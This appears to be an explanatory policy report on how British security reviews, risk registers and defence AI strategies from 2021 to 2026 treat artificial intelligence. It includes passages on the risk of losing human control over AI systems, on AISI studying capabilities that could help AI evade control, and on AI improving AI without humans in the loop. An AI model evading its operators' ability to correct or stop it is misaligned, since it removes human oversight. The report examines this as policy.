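# Artificial intelligence in UK integrated reviews, defence reviews and national security strategies, 2021 to 2026

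## How Britain writes its security reviews, and where AI fits in them

British governments set out their security policy in long public documents, issued every few years under changing names. Since 2021 these have been the Integrated Review (March 2021), an update called the Refresh (March 2023), and the Strategic Defence Review and National Security Strategy (both June 2025). All four discuss artificial intelligence (AI), mainly as a source of national power and as equipment for the armed forces. In the same years British ministers also warned, at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 and again in November 2026, that the most advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Different parts of government are responsible for these two strands of policy, so readers need to know which part writes which document to find out what Britain intends to do about dangerous AI.

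### The kinds of document

The oldest kind of security review is the defence review, in which a government weighs the threats to the country and decides how to organise and equip the armed forces. The House of Commons Library's *A guide to previous British defence reviews* traces the post-war series back to the Sandys Review of 1957 and lists at least one review in every decade since, at irregular intervals. The historian Martin Farr, in *Defence Reviews*, calls them an example of the state "engaging in extemporised planning".

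From 2010 governments widened the exercise to include counter-terrorism, aid, diplomacy, borders and cyber security. The UK government's *Global Britain in a Competitive Age* (2021) was the first to be called an integrated review, and it covered security, defence, development and foreign policy in a single text. A national security strategy is equally broad. The UK government's *National Security Strategy 2025* (2025) offers a framework for "all aspects of national security and international policy". The main difference from 2021 is that the armed forces had received a separate review three weeks earlier, with terms of reference limited to defence. Neil Melvin notes in *National Security Strategy*, a reaction from the London defence think tank RUSI, that the 2025 strategy also incorporated several other reviews.

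Narrower papers sit below these. Ministers lay a command paper before Parliament, formally at the monarch's command. In this field, the term usually means the paper in which the Ministry of Defence turns a broad review into plans for the armed forces. One accompanied the Integrated Review, and another followed the Refresh by four months, according to the dates in CBW Events' *UK defence policy/posture*. Departments also write strategies on single subjects. Several have covered AI, including a National AI Strategy in 2021, which was mostly about the economy, and a Defence AI Strategy in 2022.

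The list below includes two related events that produced no review. Liz Truss, prime minister for seven weeks in 2022, issued none of these documents.

| Date | Document or event | Prime minister |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Strategic Defence and Security Review | David Cameron |
| March 2021 | Integrated Review and defence command paper | Boris Johnson |
| June 2022 | Defence AI Strategy | Boris Johnson |
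| 13 March 2023 | Integrated Review Refresh | Rishi Sunak |
| 18 July 2023 | Defence command paper | Rishi Sunak |
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit on AI safety | Rishi Sunak |
| 2 June 2025 | Strategic Defence Review | Keir Starmer |
| 24 June 2025 | National Security Strategy | Keir Starmer |
| 30 November 2026 | Warning about human control of AI | Andy Burnham |

The 2015 review came out a few weeks before the founding of OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, so it could not have dealt with today's kind of AI. It matters mainly as a baseline. The Johnson government said, when it presented the Integrated Review, that the world had "changed considerably" since then.

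### Who writes them, and what they bind

The centre of government writes the broad documents after consulting departments and outsiders. The Integrated Review took over a year. According to the Hoover Institution, John Bew, foreign policy adviser in Downing Street from 2019 to 2024, wrote the 2021 and 2023 texts and then led production of the 2025 strategy. His involvement may partly explain any similarities between the Conservative and Labour documents. Lord Robertson, a former defence secretary and NATO secretary general, led the Strategic Defence Review from outside government and reported to the prime minister and the defence secretary.

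The prime minister and senior colleagues approve the reviews, and they discuss such matters in the National Security Council, a Cabinet committee. Prime ministers have varied widely in how much they have used it. The encyclopedia article *National Security Council (United Kingdom)* cites a report that Starmer began weekly meetings in 2024, the first in years. The Cabinet Office minister Abena Oppong-Asare (2025), in *National Security Adviser*, told Parliament that the National Security Adviser attends the council, advises the prime minister and the Cabinet, and oversees delivery of the 2025 strategy across departments.

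A review takes effect without a vote in Parliament. A minister presents it in a statement, and committees take evidence afterwards. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, which has members from both Houses, published its report on the 2025 strategy in March 2026, nine months after the strategy came out.

A review has no legal force and does not by itself allot money. The government wrote in 2021 only that the Integrated Review's objectives, which ran to 2025, would "inform" departments' policies and future Spending Reviews, in which the Treasury sets departmental budgets for several years at a time. A review can announce a sum that the Treasury has already agreed, but its other promises must wait for funding. Outside events can also set the totals. Hansard's *National Security Strategy* (2025) records the Cabinet Office minister Pat McFadden presenting the strategy while the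 prime minister was at a NATO summit, where allies expected to commit 5% of GDP to defence and wider security by 2035. *National Security Strategy 2025* (2025), the response from the industry body ADS, welcomed the strategy as a clear framework, "but not a tactical plan of action". The joint committee evidently wanted more detail on the money too, as UK Parliament's inquiry page, *The National Security Strategy* (2025), includes a letter from the committee's chair about funding commitments and a ministerial reply of January 2026.

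A review does not bind the next government, although its contracts may. The House of Commons Library notes that new ministers inherit their predecessors' forces and half-finished equipment programmes, some of which run for decades. Policy is easier to drop, and the Economics Observatory finds that governments have often reversed past reviews quickly or never carried them out. It gives the example of the 1981 Nott review. The Falklands War overtook that review's planned naval cuts within a year. Most AI commitments are also easy to drop, because a minister can set up a taskforce or a research fund in weeks and a successor can close it about as fast.

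### Who answers for AI

The UK government assigns each risk to a "lead government department". According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the department that handles a subject day to day must also identify the serious risks in it and make sure that plans exist for response and recovery. The Cabinet Office coordinates this work through a directorate created in 2025 that combines long-term resilience with crisis management.

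In broad terms, the Ministry of Defence is responsible for AI in the armed forces, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, created in February 2023, is responsible for AI policy in general. The department includes the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, which tests advanced models and advises ministers. AISI is not a regulator and can do little more than ask companies to cooperate and offer them help. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on 30 November 2026, Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluating their models. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by the prime minister.

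Before that committee, it was unclear who would coordinate the government's response to a loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A member of Parliament asked the science department this question in February 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), replied that AISI was studying the capabilities that might help AI evade human control, that a consortium called the Alignment Project was distributing up to £27 million for research, and that the government would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps. Narayan named no committee, plan or exercise, perhaps because none existed or because the minister preferred not to describe it.

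### The National Risk Register

The register is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. The current edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), was published on 14 July and covers 95 risks, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For each risk, the responsible department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and scores its impact and likelihood from one to five. Likelihood is assessed over two years for malicious acts and five years for everything else. In the previous edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the top impact score corresponded to more than 1,000 deaths or to costs in the tens of billions of pounds. A new pandemic now scores five for impact and four for likelihood, meaning a 5–25% chance. All of these are acute risks, which are distinct events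 that call for an emergency response. AI is not among them, but the government classes it, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. Chronic risks get no score because officials think probability estimates are poorly suited to them.

Critics have objected to classing AI as a chronic risk since the UK government's *National Risk Register 2023*, which gave it a short entry among its examples of such risks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, objected that AI was missing from the acute risks even though it could worsen accidents, cyberattacks and disinformation. The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025 is fuller, with four pages on AI. They cover biased outputs, poisoned training data, fraud, lost jobs and a possible arms race between states,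 and they link frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) to the design of bioweapons. They also warn that AI may outpace safety measures, but they include no scenario in which people lose control of a system.

In February 2026, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis was asked whether the next register would include loss of control over AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) did not say whether it would. He pointed to AI's place among the chronic risks and added that the science department kept its own AI risk register, which did include loss of control. When the new national edition appeared five months later, Defence Online (2026) counted seven new risks, including cyber attacks on water and data infrastructure, "digital resilience failure" and interference in democracy. Loss of control over AI is not among the additions it describes. The guide to that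 edition mostly presents AI as something that makes other risks worse, by automating cyber attacks and lowering the skill they require.

There is a decent case for classing AI as a chronic risk. Much of what it may do to employment or public trust will be gradual, and departments now have to show, at each update, how chronic risks feed into the acute ones they own. But a loss of control over AI could be sudden, and it would then meet the government's definition of an acute risk. The distinction has practical consequences because an entry for an acute risk includes a published scenario, a score and a list of the capabilities needed to respond.

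### Three framings and four dangers

Ministers describe AI in three main ways. The science-superpower framing presents it as a source of national power, growth and influence, as in the Integrated Review's aim of making Britain "a global S&T [science and technology] and responsible cyber power". The defence-adoption framing presents it as a capability that the armed forces must take up quickly. An example is the Strategic Defence Review's planned Digital Targeting Web, a network to link British military sensors, decision-makers and weapons. The frontier-risk framing presents the most capable AI as a possible cause of catastrophe, through misuse or loss of control. Burnham used this framing in November 2026 when he called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". One speaker can use more than one framing, and in the same statement Burnham also promised better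 healthcare, good jobs and growth.

"Risk" is a looser word in these texts, and covers at least four different dangers.

The most familiar danger is hostile use, in which criminals, terrorists or other states turn properly working AI against Britain. Dependence on foreign suppliers is a danger even without an attack, because another state or a company can withdraw a service, raise its price or dictate terms. The Chronic Risks Analysis gives some idea of the exposure, reporting that two companies held 70–90% of the British cloud computing market in 2023. A third danger is that Britain's own systems fail, as when a public body relies on a model that biased training data has made unreliable. Loss of control differs from ordinary failure in that the operators can no longer correct the system or switch it off. Some cases fit more than one category. An enemy who poisons training data, for instance,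 commits a hostile act that causes a British system to fail.

The MP Liam Byrne (2026) made one of these distinctions when questioning the prime minister in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He said members had worried for some time about AI giving cyber-criminals and adversaries "a new toolkit", but the urgent matter of the past month was companies using AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop".

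The four problems should be kept separate because a remedy for one can make another worse. Better defence against hostile use often means using more AI. If Britain buys that AI in a hurry from American companies, it becomes more dependent on them, and if the armed forces field it before testing it properly, they risk failures. People who mainly fear losing control of AI might not want more capable systems built so quickly at all.

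### Four questions for each case

The documents and events from 2021 to 2026 differ a good deal in length and purpose, but they can be compared on four questions: what ministers say AI is, which of the four dangers they name, what they promise and whether they have funded it, and who is responsible for carrying it out. The public register draws on a classified assessment, so the government may have privately assessed a danger that it does not name in print. Responsibility may lie with a particular minister or department, or with the government in general, which can mean that nobody is responsible in practice.

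## The 2021 Integrated Review: AI as a measure of national power

The Johnson government published the Integrated Review on 16 March 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, a little over a year after Britain left the European Union and twenty months before the release of ChatGPT. The review is very long and mentions AI by name in about ten places, each time as a national strength, a tool for some public body or a field worth investing in. It discusses the dangers of technology in separate passages, none of which mentions AI.

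Officials had invited outside views in August 2020 and received more than 450 submissions. Kenneth Payne's *Artificial Intelligence in the Integrated Review* (2020), submitted as evidence from the Defence Studies Department of King's College London, described AI as "poised to make a significant contribution" to many aspects of defence and national security. The review evidently reflected the same view, although it was concerned with the economy at least as much as with the armed forces.

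### The aim for 2030

Johnson wrote in the foreword that Britain would secure its status as a "Science and Tech Superpower" by 2030. The Integrated Review explained that this goal meant being recognised as "remaining at least third in the world in relevant performance measures" for research and innovation, and having a leading edge in critical areas such as AI.

The target of remaining third is less demanding than it sounds, because Britain only has to avoid falling back and the Integrated Review never names the relevant measures. The Review reports that Britain was fourth in the Global Innovation Index, third for technology companies worth over $1 billion and second for Nobel prizes, but it gives no ranking for AI and does not define a leading edge.

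Officials justified the target by arguing that technology gives states power. They expected four trends to shape the decade, including rapid technological change, which they analysed under the heading "science and technology as a metric of power", although they argued mostly that technology produces power rather than measures it. In their view, states compete over technology because it brings economic, political and military advantages at the same time. The leading countries were spending heavily to stay ahead, large companies were absorbing the inventions of small ones, and some governments were backing their national firms across the whole economy. A country that fell behind would lose sales and have less influence than the leaders over the standards and rules that everyone would follow.

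The government therefore made "sustaining strategic advantage through science and technology" the first of its four objectives to 2025. The others were an open international order, stronger security and defence, and resilience at home and overseas. Ministers described the first objective as an essential foundation for the rest. Its two goals were to build up British science and technology in general and to secure Britain's position as a "responsible, democratic cyber power".

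The Integrated Review also admitted that government support for an invention in Britain often runs out after the early research, before anyone has a product to sell, and that the invention then sometimes moves abroad.

### Own, collaborate or access

Britain is too small to lead in everything, so the review included a method for choosing, the own-collaborate-access framework. It would guide government decisions in priority fields such as AI, quantum technologies and engineering biology.

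New teams inside government would first scan for emerging technologies and assess them. Officials would then pick priorities using two tests. A technology would pass the first if it had the greatest social and economic potential, or if progress in it would help with the most pressing global problems. It would pass the second if Britain could establish a lead in it, or if depending on "non-allied sources of supply" would carry unacceptable risks to the national interest. It is unclear from the text whether a technology must pass both tests or only one.

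Once a field is a priority, ministers decide how Britain should get hold of the technology.

| Option | Britain's position | What government might do |
|---|---|---|
| Own | Leads in new developments and owns them, from discovery to large-scale manufacture and sale | Improve funding, regulation and incentives for universities and businesses |
| Collaborate | Makes a unique contribution that lets it work with others | Find strategic partners and create the right market and regulatory conditions |
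| Access | Acquires critical technology from elsewhere through options, deals and relationships | Set up schemes for investing in technology companies |

The options overlap because, as the government noted, owning a technology "will always involve elements of collaboration and access". The government also wanted officials to adopt commercial practices, such as paying for an option on a technology that Britain had neither invented nor bought outright. Private companies and universities would do most of the work, with the state supporting them and sometimes buying from them.

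AI easily passes the tests. Ministers credited it with accelerating scientific discovery, and their case study on AI opens with the claim that Britain had "established an early lead" thanks to home-grown research, start-ups and a history of innovation in computing. The case study does not assign AI to any of the three options. Most of what it describes looks like "own": a larger supply of skilled people, fellowships for leading researchers, more investment in research and wider adoption. The search for foreign partners on research, ethics and regulation belongs under "collaborate".

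Nothing in the case study fits "access", although Britain was arguably most exposed there. The case study leaves out the chips and data centres that companies need to train large models, which Britain largely gets from foreign suppliers. This was probably an oversight, because the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), published six months later, listed computing power as one of four main drivers of progress in AI, alongside people, data and finance. The strategy also included a promise to review how much computing power Britain needed.

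The review's definition of "own" is demanding. Under it, Britain did not own the work of DeepMind, which made its discoveries in London but belonged to Google, in California. According to the BBC's *Technology and science move to the heart of UK security*, DeepMind was world-class, and some officials still regarded its sale to Google as a strategic loss. Yet the framework would have given officials no reason to raise concerns, because its test of dependence covers only suppliers outside Britain's alliances.

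No step in the framework requires anyone to ask whether a technology is dangerous in itself. A field that promised large benefits and in which Britain led would pass both tests even if its systems were hard to control, and ministers following the framework would look for ways to fund it. They would have no fourth option of slowing down, or of going ahead only after a safety test. The only risk that counts in choosing priorities is that an unfriendly supplier might control something Britain needs.

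The review's passage on rules also gave no guidance on what to do about an AI system that its operators could not correct, though safety is arguably a job for regulators rather than for a tool that directs research effort. In that passage, the government promised to build transparency and accountability into new technologies "from the outset", and to use its G7 presidency to host a Future Tech Forum, where governments, companies and academics would discuss common principles. These promises concerned rights, openness and technical standards.

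The treatment of biology suggests that the government could consider both the benefits and the risks of a technology when it chose to. The case study on engineering biology is as optimistic as the one on AI, but the government also promised to strengthen the country's biosecurity and defined biological risk to include an accidental release from a laboratory. The review contains no comparable commitment or definition of risk for AI.

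### The money

The review's annex lists sums the Treasury had already agreed in the 2020 Spending Review. The annex and the main text together include four figures relevant to AI.

| Sum | Purpose | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| At least £6.6 billion over four years | Defence research and development | Not stated |
| At least £800 million | The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a new funder of high-risk research | Not stated |
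| £695 million extra, 2021–22 to 2024–25 | Research and development in the intelligence agencies | Not stated |
| Nearly £1 billion | AI partnership between government, industry and academia | All of it |

The Integrated Review is vaguest about the largest sum, £6.6 billion. The main text twice gives examples of the fields the money would support, including space, cyber, quantum technologies, engineering biology, directed-energy weapons and high-speed missiles, but neither list includes AI. The government linked the money to AI only in the annex, where it wrote that the funding would enable "research into AI and other battle-winning technologies". Since the lists were only examples, AI may have received a good deal of the money, but a reader in 2021 could not have worked out how much.

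The only sum devoted wholly to AI was for a partnership that the UK government dated to April 2018, almost three years before the review. The partnership was with industry, so not all of the money was public. The National AI Strategy put total government investment in AI since 2014 at more than £2.3 billion. This included £250 million for a health service AI laboratory, £250 million for self-driving and connected vehicles, up to £100 million for doctoral training and over £372 million of investment in British AI companies. Of these examples, the health laboratory was the closest to safety research, as its purpose was to speed up the "safe adoption" of AI in medicine and care.

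The review also promised the armed forces a defence AI strategy and a new centre to accelerate the use of AI, without giving a cost for either. The accompanying defence command paper covered military AI in more detail.

### The dangers it names

The UK government also described harms from technology. It expected new opportunities for attack in cyberspace and space, and singled out the spread of online disinformation. It expected automation to weaken social cohesion by reshaping the labour market. It warned that surveillance tools were becoming more widely available, eroding privacy and liberty, and that authoritarian states would use technology for political control. In response to some of these problems, ministers planned a new cyber strategy and an online safety law, and promised to anticipate the needs of people who lost their jobs to automation.

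The Integrated Review therefore covers hostile use well, though for technology in general. It treats dependence on foreign suppliers as a danger when the supplier is not an ally. It at most hints that Britain's own AI could fail, in phrases about ethical adoption and accountability. It does not address loss of control at all. The full text, including the annexes, contains no mention of AI accidents, systems whose goals diverge from those of their makers, or machines with general intelligence.

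The Integrated Review did consider extreme scenarios. It said that climate change and biodiversity loss would "threaten the future of humanity" if unchecked, and that a terrorist group was likely to carry out a successful chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack by 2030. It promised to prepare for "low-probability, catastrophic-impact events", and noted that officials were already reviewing the method behind the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It also promised to recommend changes to international controls on weapons of mass destruction to take account of "new routes" that technology was opening up. An official worried about AI-assisted bioweapons could have cited this last commitment, but it does not mention AI either.

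The Integrated Review comes closest to treating a new technology as a possible catastrophe in its passage on nuclear weapons. Britain promises not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against any state that has none and belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, unless that state is in material breach of its obligations. In 2021 ministers kept this assurance but reserved the right to review it if future threats made that necessary. They named threats from weapons of mass destruction, such as chemical and biological weapons, "or emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact".

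This amounts to an official statement that some new technology might one day do as much harm as a weapon of mass destruction. Ministers did not say which technology. It could be AI, which is among the review's priority fields, but a cyber weapon fits at least as well. The reservation is also a weak commitment, because reserving the right to review a promise falls well short of making a threat. The passage addresses what a hostile state might do and relies on deterrence, which would be of no use against an AI system that its own operators, who might be British, could no longer stop.

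### GCHQ, the National AI Strategy and general intelligence

The government listed an ethical framework for AI at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, among its recent achievements. GCHQ had published *Pioneering a New National Security* on 25 February 2021, less than three weeks before the review. In it the agency committed itself to fairness, empowerment, transparency and accountability, and described some of its procedures for meeting those commitments. Staff assess whether the intrusion into privacy is necessary and proportionate before they use operational data to train or test an AI system, and again when they apply the software to live intelligence data. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, an outside body, can audit the results. The software would gather information and highlight what seemed significant, and human analysts would make the decisions.

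A critic writing for the online forum about:intel praised the exercise's openness but found the framework vague. The critic wanted a concrete approach grounded in human rights, and questioned how GCHQ understood the legal test of whether a measure is "necessary in a democratic society". The complaint about vagueness is fair for a list of values. The assessments and audits are more concrete, but they deal only with privacy, one of the ways an AI system can go wrong.

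GCHQ was dismissive about more powerful systems. It wrote that AI at the time could tackle only tightly defined problems, and only with human support. It said engineers would "certainly not" create computers that could truly replace people, at least for the foreseeable future, and that machines with general intelligence, such as HAL in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, remained "firmly the stuff of science fiction".

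Seven months later, ministers took a different line in the National AI Strategy. The government wrote that it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, along with the "unforeseeable changes" that such a system would bring to Britain and the world. Artificial general intelligence usually means a system that can match people across most intellectual tasks, and it is "non-aligned" if it pursues goals that people did not intend. Earlier in the strategy, the government acknowledged that the idea might seem like science fiction, but added that concern about it was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". Burnham's warning of November 2026 is much closer to this position than to GCHQ's.

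The strategy also tasked the Office for AI, which handled AI policy across government, with coordinating an assessment of long-term risks and checking whether the state had enough technical expertise. Within six months, the government would set up teams to watch for new developments in AI safety. Ministers would work with defence and security officials and leading researchers to learn how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks", though this was among the actions with the longest timetable, the next twelve months and beyond. Central government would also "consider narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue". The passage on risk gave no budget for any of this work and made no minister personally responsible for it.

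It is easy to overstate the importance of this one sentence, which appears near the end of a strategy of some sixty pages, most of them about skills, investment and growth. According to the strategy, the government's "first focus" was on the AI that already existed. The foreword, signed by the business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, and the culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, does not mention any danger from AI.

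Even so, the frontier-risk framing had entered official policy by the autumn of 2021 through an economic strategy from the business and culture ministries, whereas the Integrated Review, the government's main statement on national security, had left it out. AI had not changed enough between March and September to explain the difference. It probably had more to do with who wrote each document and whom they consulted. The AI Council, a group of outside experts, had gathered evidence and surveyed the field for the strategy.

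### Critics, and the aim since

Most criticism in 2021 questioned whether Britain could achieve the ambition. The BBC concluded that superpower status might be "a tough promise to deliver on". It pointed out that American and Chinese investment would far exceed Britain's, and that Britain had a long record of failing to grow large technology companies from its own research. It also doubted that the international staff of British companies and universities would all want to work on defence. In the United States, a staff revolt had led Google to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon scheme to identify objects in drone footage with AI. China had also invested heavily in setting technical standards, so Britain and its allies had to catch up.

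Kieron Flanagan, a science policy researcher at the University of Manchester, said in Times Higher Education's *UK ‘science superpower’ status to bring ‘strategic advantage’* (2021) that the review only partly convinced him that there was joined-up thinking behind it. He objected that it presented technological leadership in nationalistic, zero-sum terms, as if Britain could be self-sufficient, when China was going to account for a growing share of the world's science. His criticism is a fair description of the superpower slogan but a little harsh on the framework, since two of its three options involve relying on other countries.

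The most specific advice on AI had come while officials were still preparing the review. In RUSI's *Artificial Intelligence and the Integrated Review*, Alexander Babuta asked the government to set clearer priorities among the possible uses of AI in defence and security. He wanted it to start with routine work such as administration and data management, where the benefits were most immediate and the ethical problems fewest. It could then adapt tools, such as language processing, that were already common in other sectors, and fund small trials of anything more experimental. Babuta also recommended hiring and training a core group of data scientists inside government, and testing commercial products before signing long contracts.

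Ministers did not follow this advice in the published text. They promised to speed up the adoption of AI "across the full spectrum of our capabilities and activities" and did not rank any use above another.

Babuta considered specific forecasts more than a decade ahead highly speculative, and warned against letting "hyperbolic 'worst-case scenario' outcomes" guide policy. This was sensible advice for someone buying software in 2020, but for a review that looked ahead to 2030 it would have been a reason to leave out the risks that ministers were discussing at Bletchley in 2023.

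By September 2021 the government had created a National Science and Technology Council, an Office for Science and Technology Strategy and the post of National Technology Adviser to support its 2030 aim and help work out which capabilities Britain needed. It also made stronger claims about AI. The National AI Strategy set out a ten-year plan "to make Britain a global AI superpower", but its summary said Britain already was one. Its evidence included Britain's third place, behind the United States and China, in both private investment in AI companies in 2020 and the number of such companies. The government promised to publish indicators of progress separately.

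Johnson left office in 2022, eight years before the 2030 deadline. Under Sunak, ministers narrowed the focus to a list of priority technologies that included AI. Because there are no agreed measures of success, a future government will have some freedom to decide whether Britain has met the goal. DeepMind remains an awkward case, since it is still based in London and owned by Google.

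## The 2022 Defence AI Strategy and Parliament's findings on it

The Integrated Review promised the armed forces an AI strategy and an AI centre but left the details to the Ministry of Defence. The ministry's command paper, *Defence in a competitive age* (2021), repeated both promises the same month. Officials kept them in 2022, when they also issued ethical principles and a policy on autonomous weapons. Two parliamentary committees later examined the results. The Lords committee worried mainly about human control of weapons, while the Commons committee thought the ministry was adopting AI too slowly.

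### From command paper to strategy

Officials wrote in the command paper that AI would speed up decisions, extend the reach of British forces and take over "dull, dirty and dangerous" tasks. They thought future conflicts might be "won or lost on the speed and efficacy of the AI solutions employed". This was part of their broader argument that military strength would depend less on numbers of people and platforms, and more on information and automation. Under the same plan the Army would shrink from 76,000 full-time trained soldiers to 72,500 by 2025.

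The UK Ministry of Defence mentioned "significant investments" in AI without giving a figure. The closest figure is more than £60 million over four years for a programme on future testing, which also had to consider novel weapons, simulations and space systems.

The UK Ministry of Defence published its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* on 15 June 2022, nearly four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In the foreword, the defence secretary, Ben Wallace, complained that AI was "all too often spoken about as a potential threat". The ministry aimed to become, in AI, "the world's most effective, efficient, trusted and influential Defence organisation for our size". The qualifier "for our size" makes this aim more modest than superpower status, but no easier to measure.

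The 2022 Defence AI Strategy set four objectives: to make the Ministry of Defence "AI ready", adopt AI "at pace and scale", strengthen the British companies and universities that work on defence AI, and influence how AI develops around the world. For adoption, it distinguished "AI Now", mature techniques that the forces could use with little adaptation in logistics, maintenance or intelligence analysis, from "AI Next", research that might one day give them a decisive advantage in war. More than 200 AI research programmes were already under way. In May 2021, soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade tried a machine-learning tool that processed information about terrain and surroundings. The ministry reported that the tool cut planning time significantly and did at least as well as the human team, but gave no numbers.

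The strategy acknowledges that the ministry's data was "too often stove-piped, badly curated, undervalued and even discarded", and that the ministry risked a severe shortage of skills. Officials promised to consider extra pay for AI specialists, to require every senior leader to understand the basics, and to provide cloud computing for secret material by the end of 2022 and for even more sensitive material by 2024.

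Part of this work went to the new Defence AI Centre, which began operating in April 2022 with staff from the ministry's digital arm, research laboratory and procurement body. The centre promotes AI across the forces, helps projects grow from prototypes into wide use, and supplies shared data, tools and expertise. According to the ministry, defence AI as a whole had "no single overall owner". A separate team, the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, writes the policy, and the individual services and other large organisations run most of the projects. The second permanent secretary, who is the department's second most senior civil servant, and the vice-chief of the defence staff oversee this work. The chapter on implementation set every part of the ministry a six-month deadline to respond and scheduled an update after two years, but gave no sums of money.

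The UK Ministry of Defence went further than the Integrated Review on technological dependence. The ministry promised to study where Britain was weak in AI, "including hardware dependencies". It would then work out which technologies it needed on British soil, which it could develop with allies, and which were so common that they posed little risk.

### Extreme risks and arms races

The strategy also commits the ministry to "considering extreme and even existential risks which may arise". Existential risks threaten human extinction or something comparably bad. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which had commented on earlier drafts, welcomed the phrase as one of several that reflected its recommendations. It also asked the ministry to set up an advisory panel on extreme risks from AI in defence. Outside experts probably helped get the subject included, as with the National AI Strategy the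 year before.

The passage does not describe any existential risk, and the ministry was vague about what it would do, promising only wargames, scenario studies, "red-teaming" (in which staff attack their own side's plans) and discussions with allies and academics. A few paragraphs later, officials wrote that, as an enabling technology, "AI is not itself a threat". This implies that all the danger comes from the people who use AI, which is hard to reconcile with the risk of an AI system that nobody controls.

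Officials were much more specific about accidents between armed forces. They expected AI-enabled forces to operate at increasing speed and sometimes to behave unexpectedly. This might be by design, or because several systems had interacted badly or an enemy had tampered with them. Some systems would malfunction, especially if states lowered their safety standards to deploy faster. With fewer humans involved, the result could be "spirals of violence and escalation". The ministry proposed codes of conduct and other confidence-building measures, and thought it critical to talk to potential adversaries. It also hoped to learn from finance, where firms compete fiercely at high speed but have protocols to limit shocks.

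In the strategy, the UK Ministry of Defence insisted that there must be no "race to the bottom", meaning a pursuit of capability without regard for responsibilities and safeguards. But it also wrote that it must develop, test and deploy algorithms "faster than our adversaries" and be "prepared to tolerate increased risk". Officials argued that there was no real conflict, because good safeguards give people the confidence to adopt AI quickly. This is partly right, since commanders will avoid using a system they distrust. But thorough testing takes time, and the ministry wanted to clear some algorithms for use within hours.

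### The five principles

The companion policy, the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), contains five ethical principles that apply to everything from office software to weapons. Officials wrote them with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, after consulting more than 100 experts over 18 months. The table combines the principles with the more detailed duties the ministry added in 2024.

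| Principle | Commanders and operators | Developers and suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centricity | Weigh the effects on everyone involved, including civilians and the targets of an attack | Identify those people early, and involve users in design and testing |
| Responsibility | Accept a system only if the lines of responsibility are clear and they can control it to a degree that matches the risk | Answer for the parts they build or integrate |
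| Understanding | Know what the system is for, how it can fail and when not to use it | Build in ways to interpret the system, and allow audits of it or its outputs |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Watch for new harms as the system learns or moves to a new setting | Check data, algorithms and models for unwanted bias |
| Reliability | Keep to the conditions for which the system was designed | Demonstrate performance and security, including the response to unexpected inputs |

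The principle of responsibility is probably the most demanding for a commander, because it gives the officer accountable for a system's safety a reason to reject the system.

The ministry explained its approach to AI by comparing it to electricity. Engineers planning a ship start from what they want it to do, and deal with the electrical hazards during design and manufacture. The ministry wanted to treat AI in the same way, and rejected "early self-imposed limitations" as arbitrary and likely to go out of date. The comparison works well enough for payroll software, but less well for systems that learn after delivery. The same policy lists the unpredictability of such systems among the main challenges of using AI in defence.

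### Autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons

The UK Ministry of Defence does not rule out AI in weapons, but it requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that finds, chooses and attacks its own targets. That involvement could mean supervising the weapon as it operates or setting its "operational parameters" beforehand. In the second case, someone might decide where, when and against what the weapon may fire, and then leave it to work. The ministry gives the example of a ship that may have to open fire faster than a human could react when hypersonic missiles attack it.

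An annex adds that Britain has no "fully autonomous weapon systems" at present and "no intention of developing them". This assurance is narrower than it seems, because the ministry objects to weapons that attack without context-appropriate human involvement, and setting the parameters can count as involvement. A weapon that picks its own targets within a fixed area and period might therefore be acceptable, and officials decide such questions case by case. The flexibility has a military purpose, since requiring a person to approve every shot could get a ship's crew killed. But it also makes it hard for anyone outside the ministry to tell which weapons the policy forbids.

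Officials thought existing law was the best way to regulate these weapons. International humanitarian law already requires armed forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to keep harm proportionate, and Britain reviews the legality of every new weapon. In United Nations talks, the government preferred to build norms of good practice and warned that states would struggle to agree on definitions. The ministry's AI ethics panel included academics, an engineer from the arms company BAE Systems and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons. The panel helped shape the five principles but had no part in the policy on autonomous weapons or AI safety.

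In the strategy, the UK Ministry of Defence pledged to ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", however it used AI in its strategic systems, and encouraged other nuclear states to promise the same. It said AI might weaken nuclear stability by encouraging escalation at machine speed, or strengthen it by giving leaders better information and so helping them avoid miscalculation.

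Political control is a fairly narrow guarantee. A prime minister could keep sole authority to launch but rely on AI to identify an incoming missile, and a false alarm would then mislead the prime minister. Britain, the United States and France made a broader pledge that summer at the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. That wording covers the information a leader receives, but it still allows AI to help produce it.

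### The Lords inquiry

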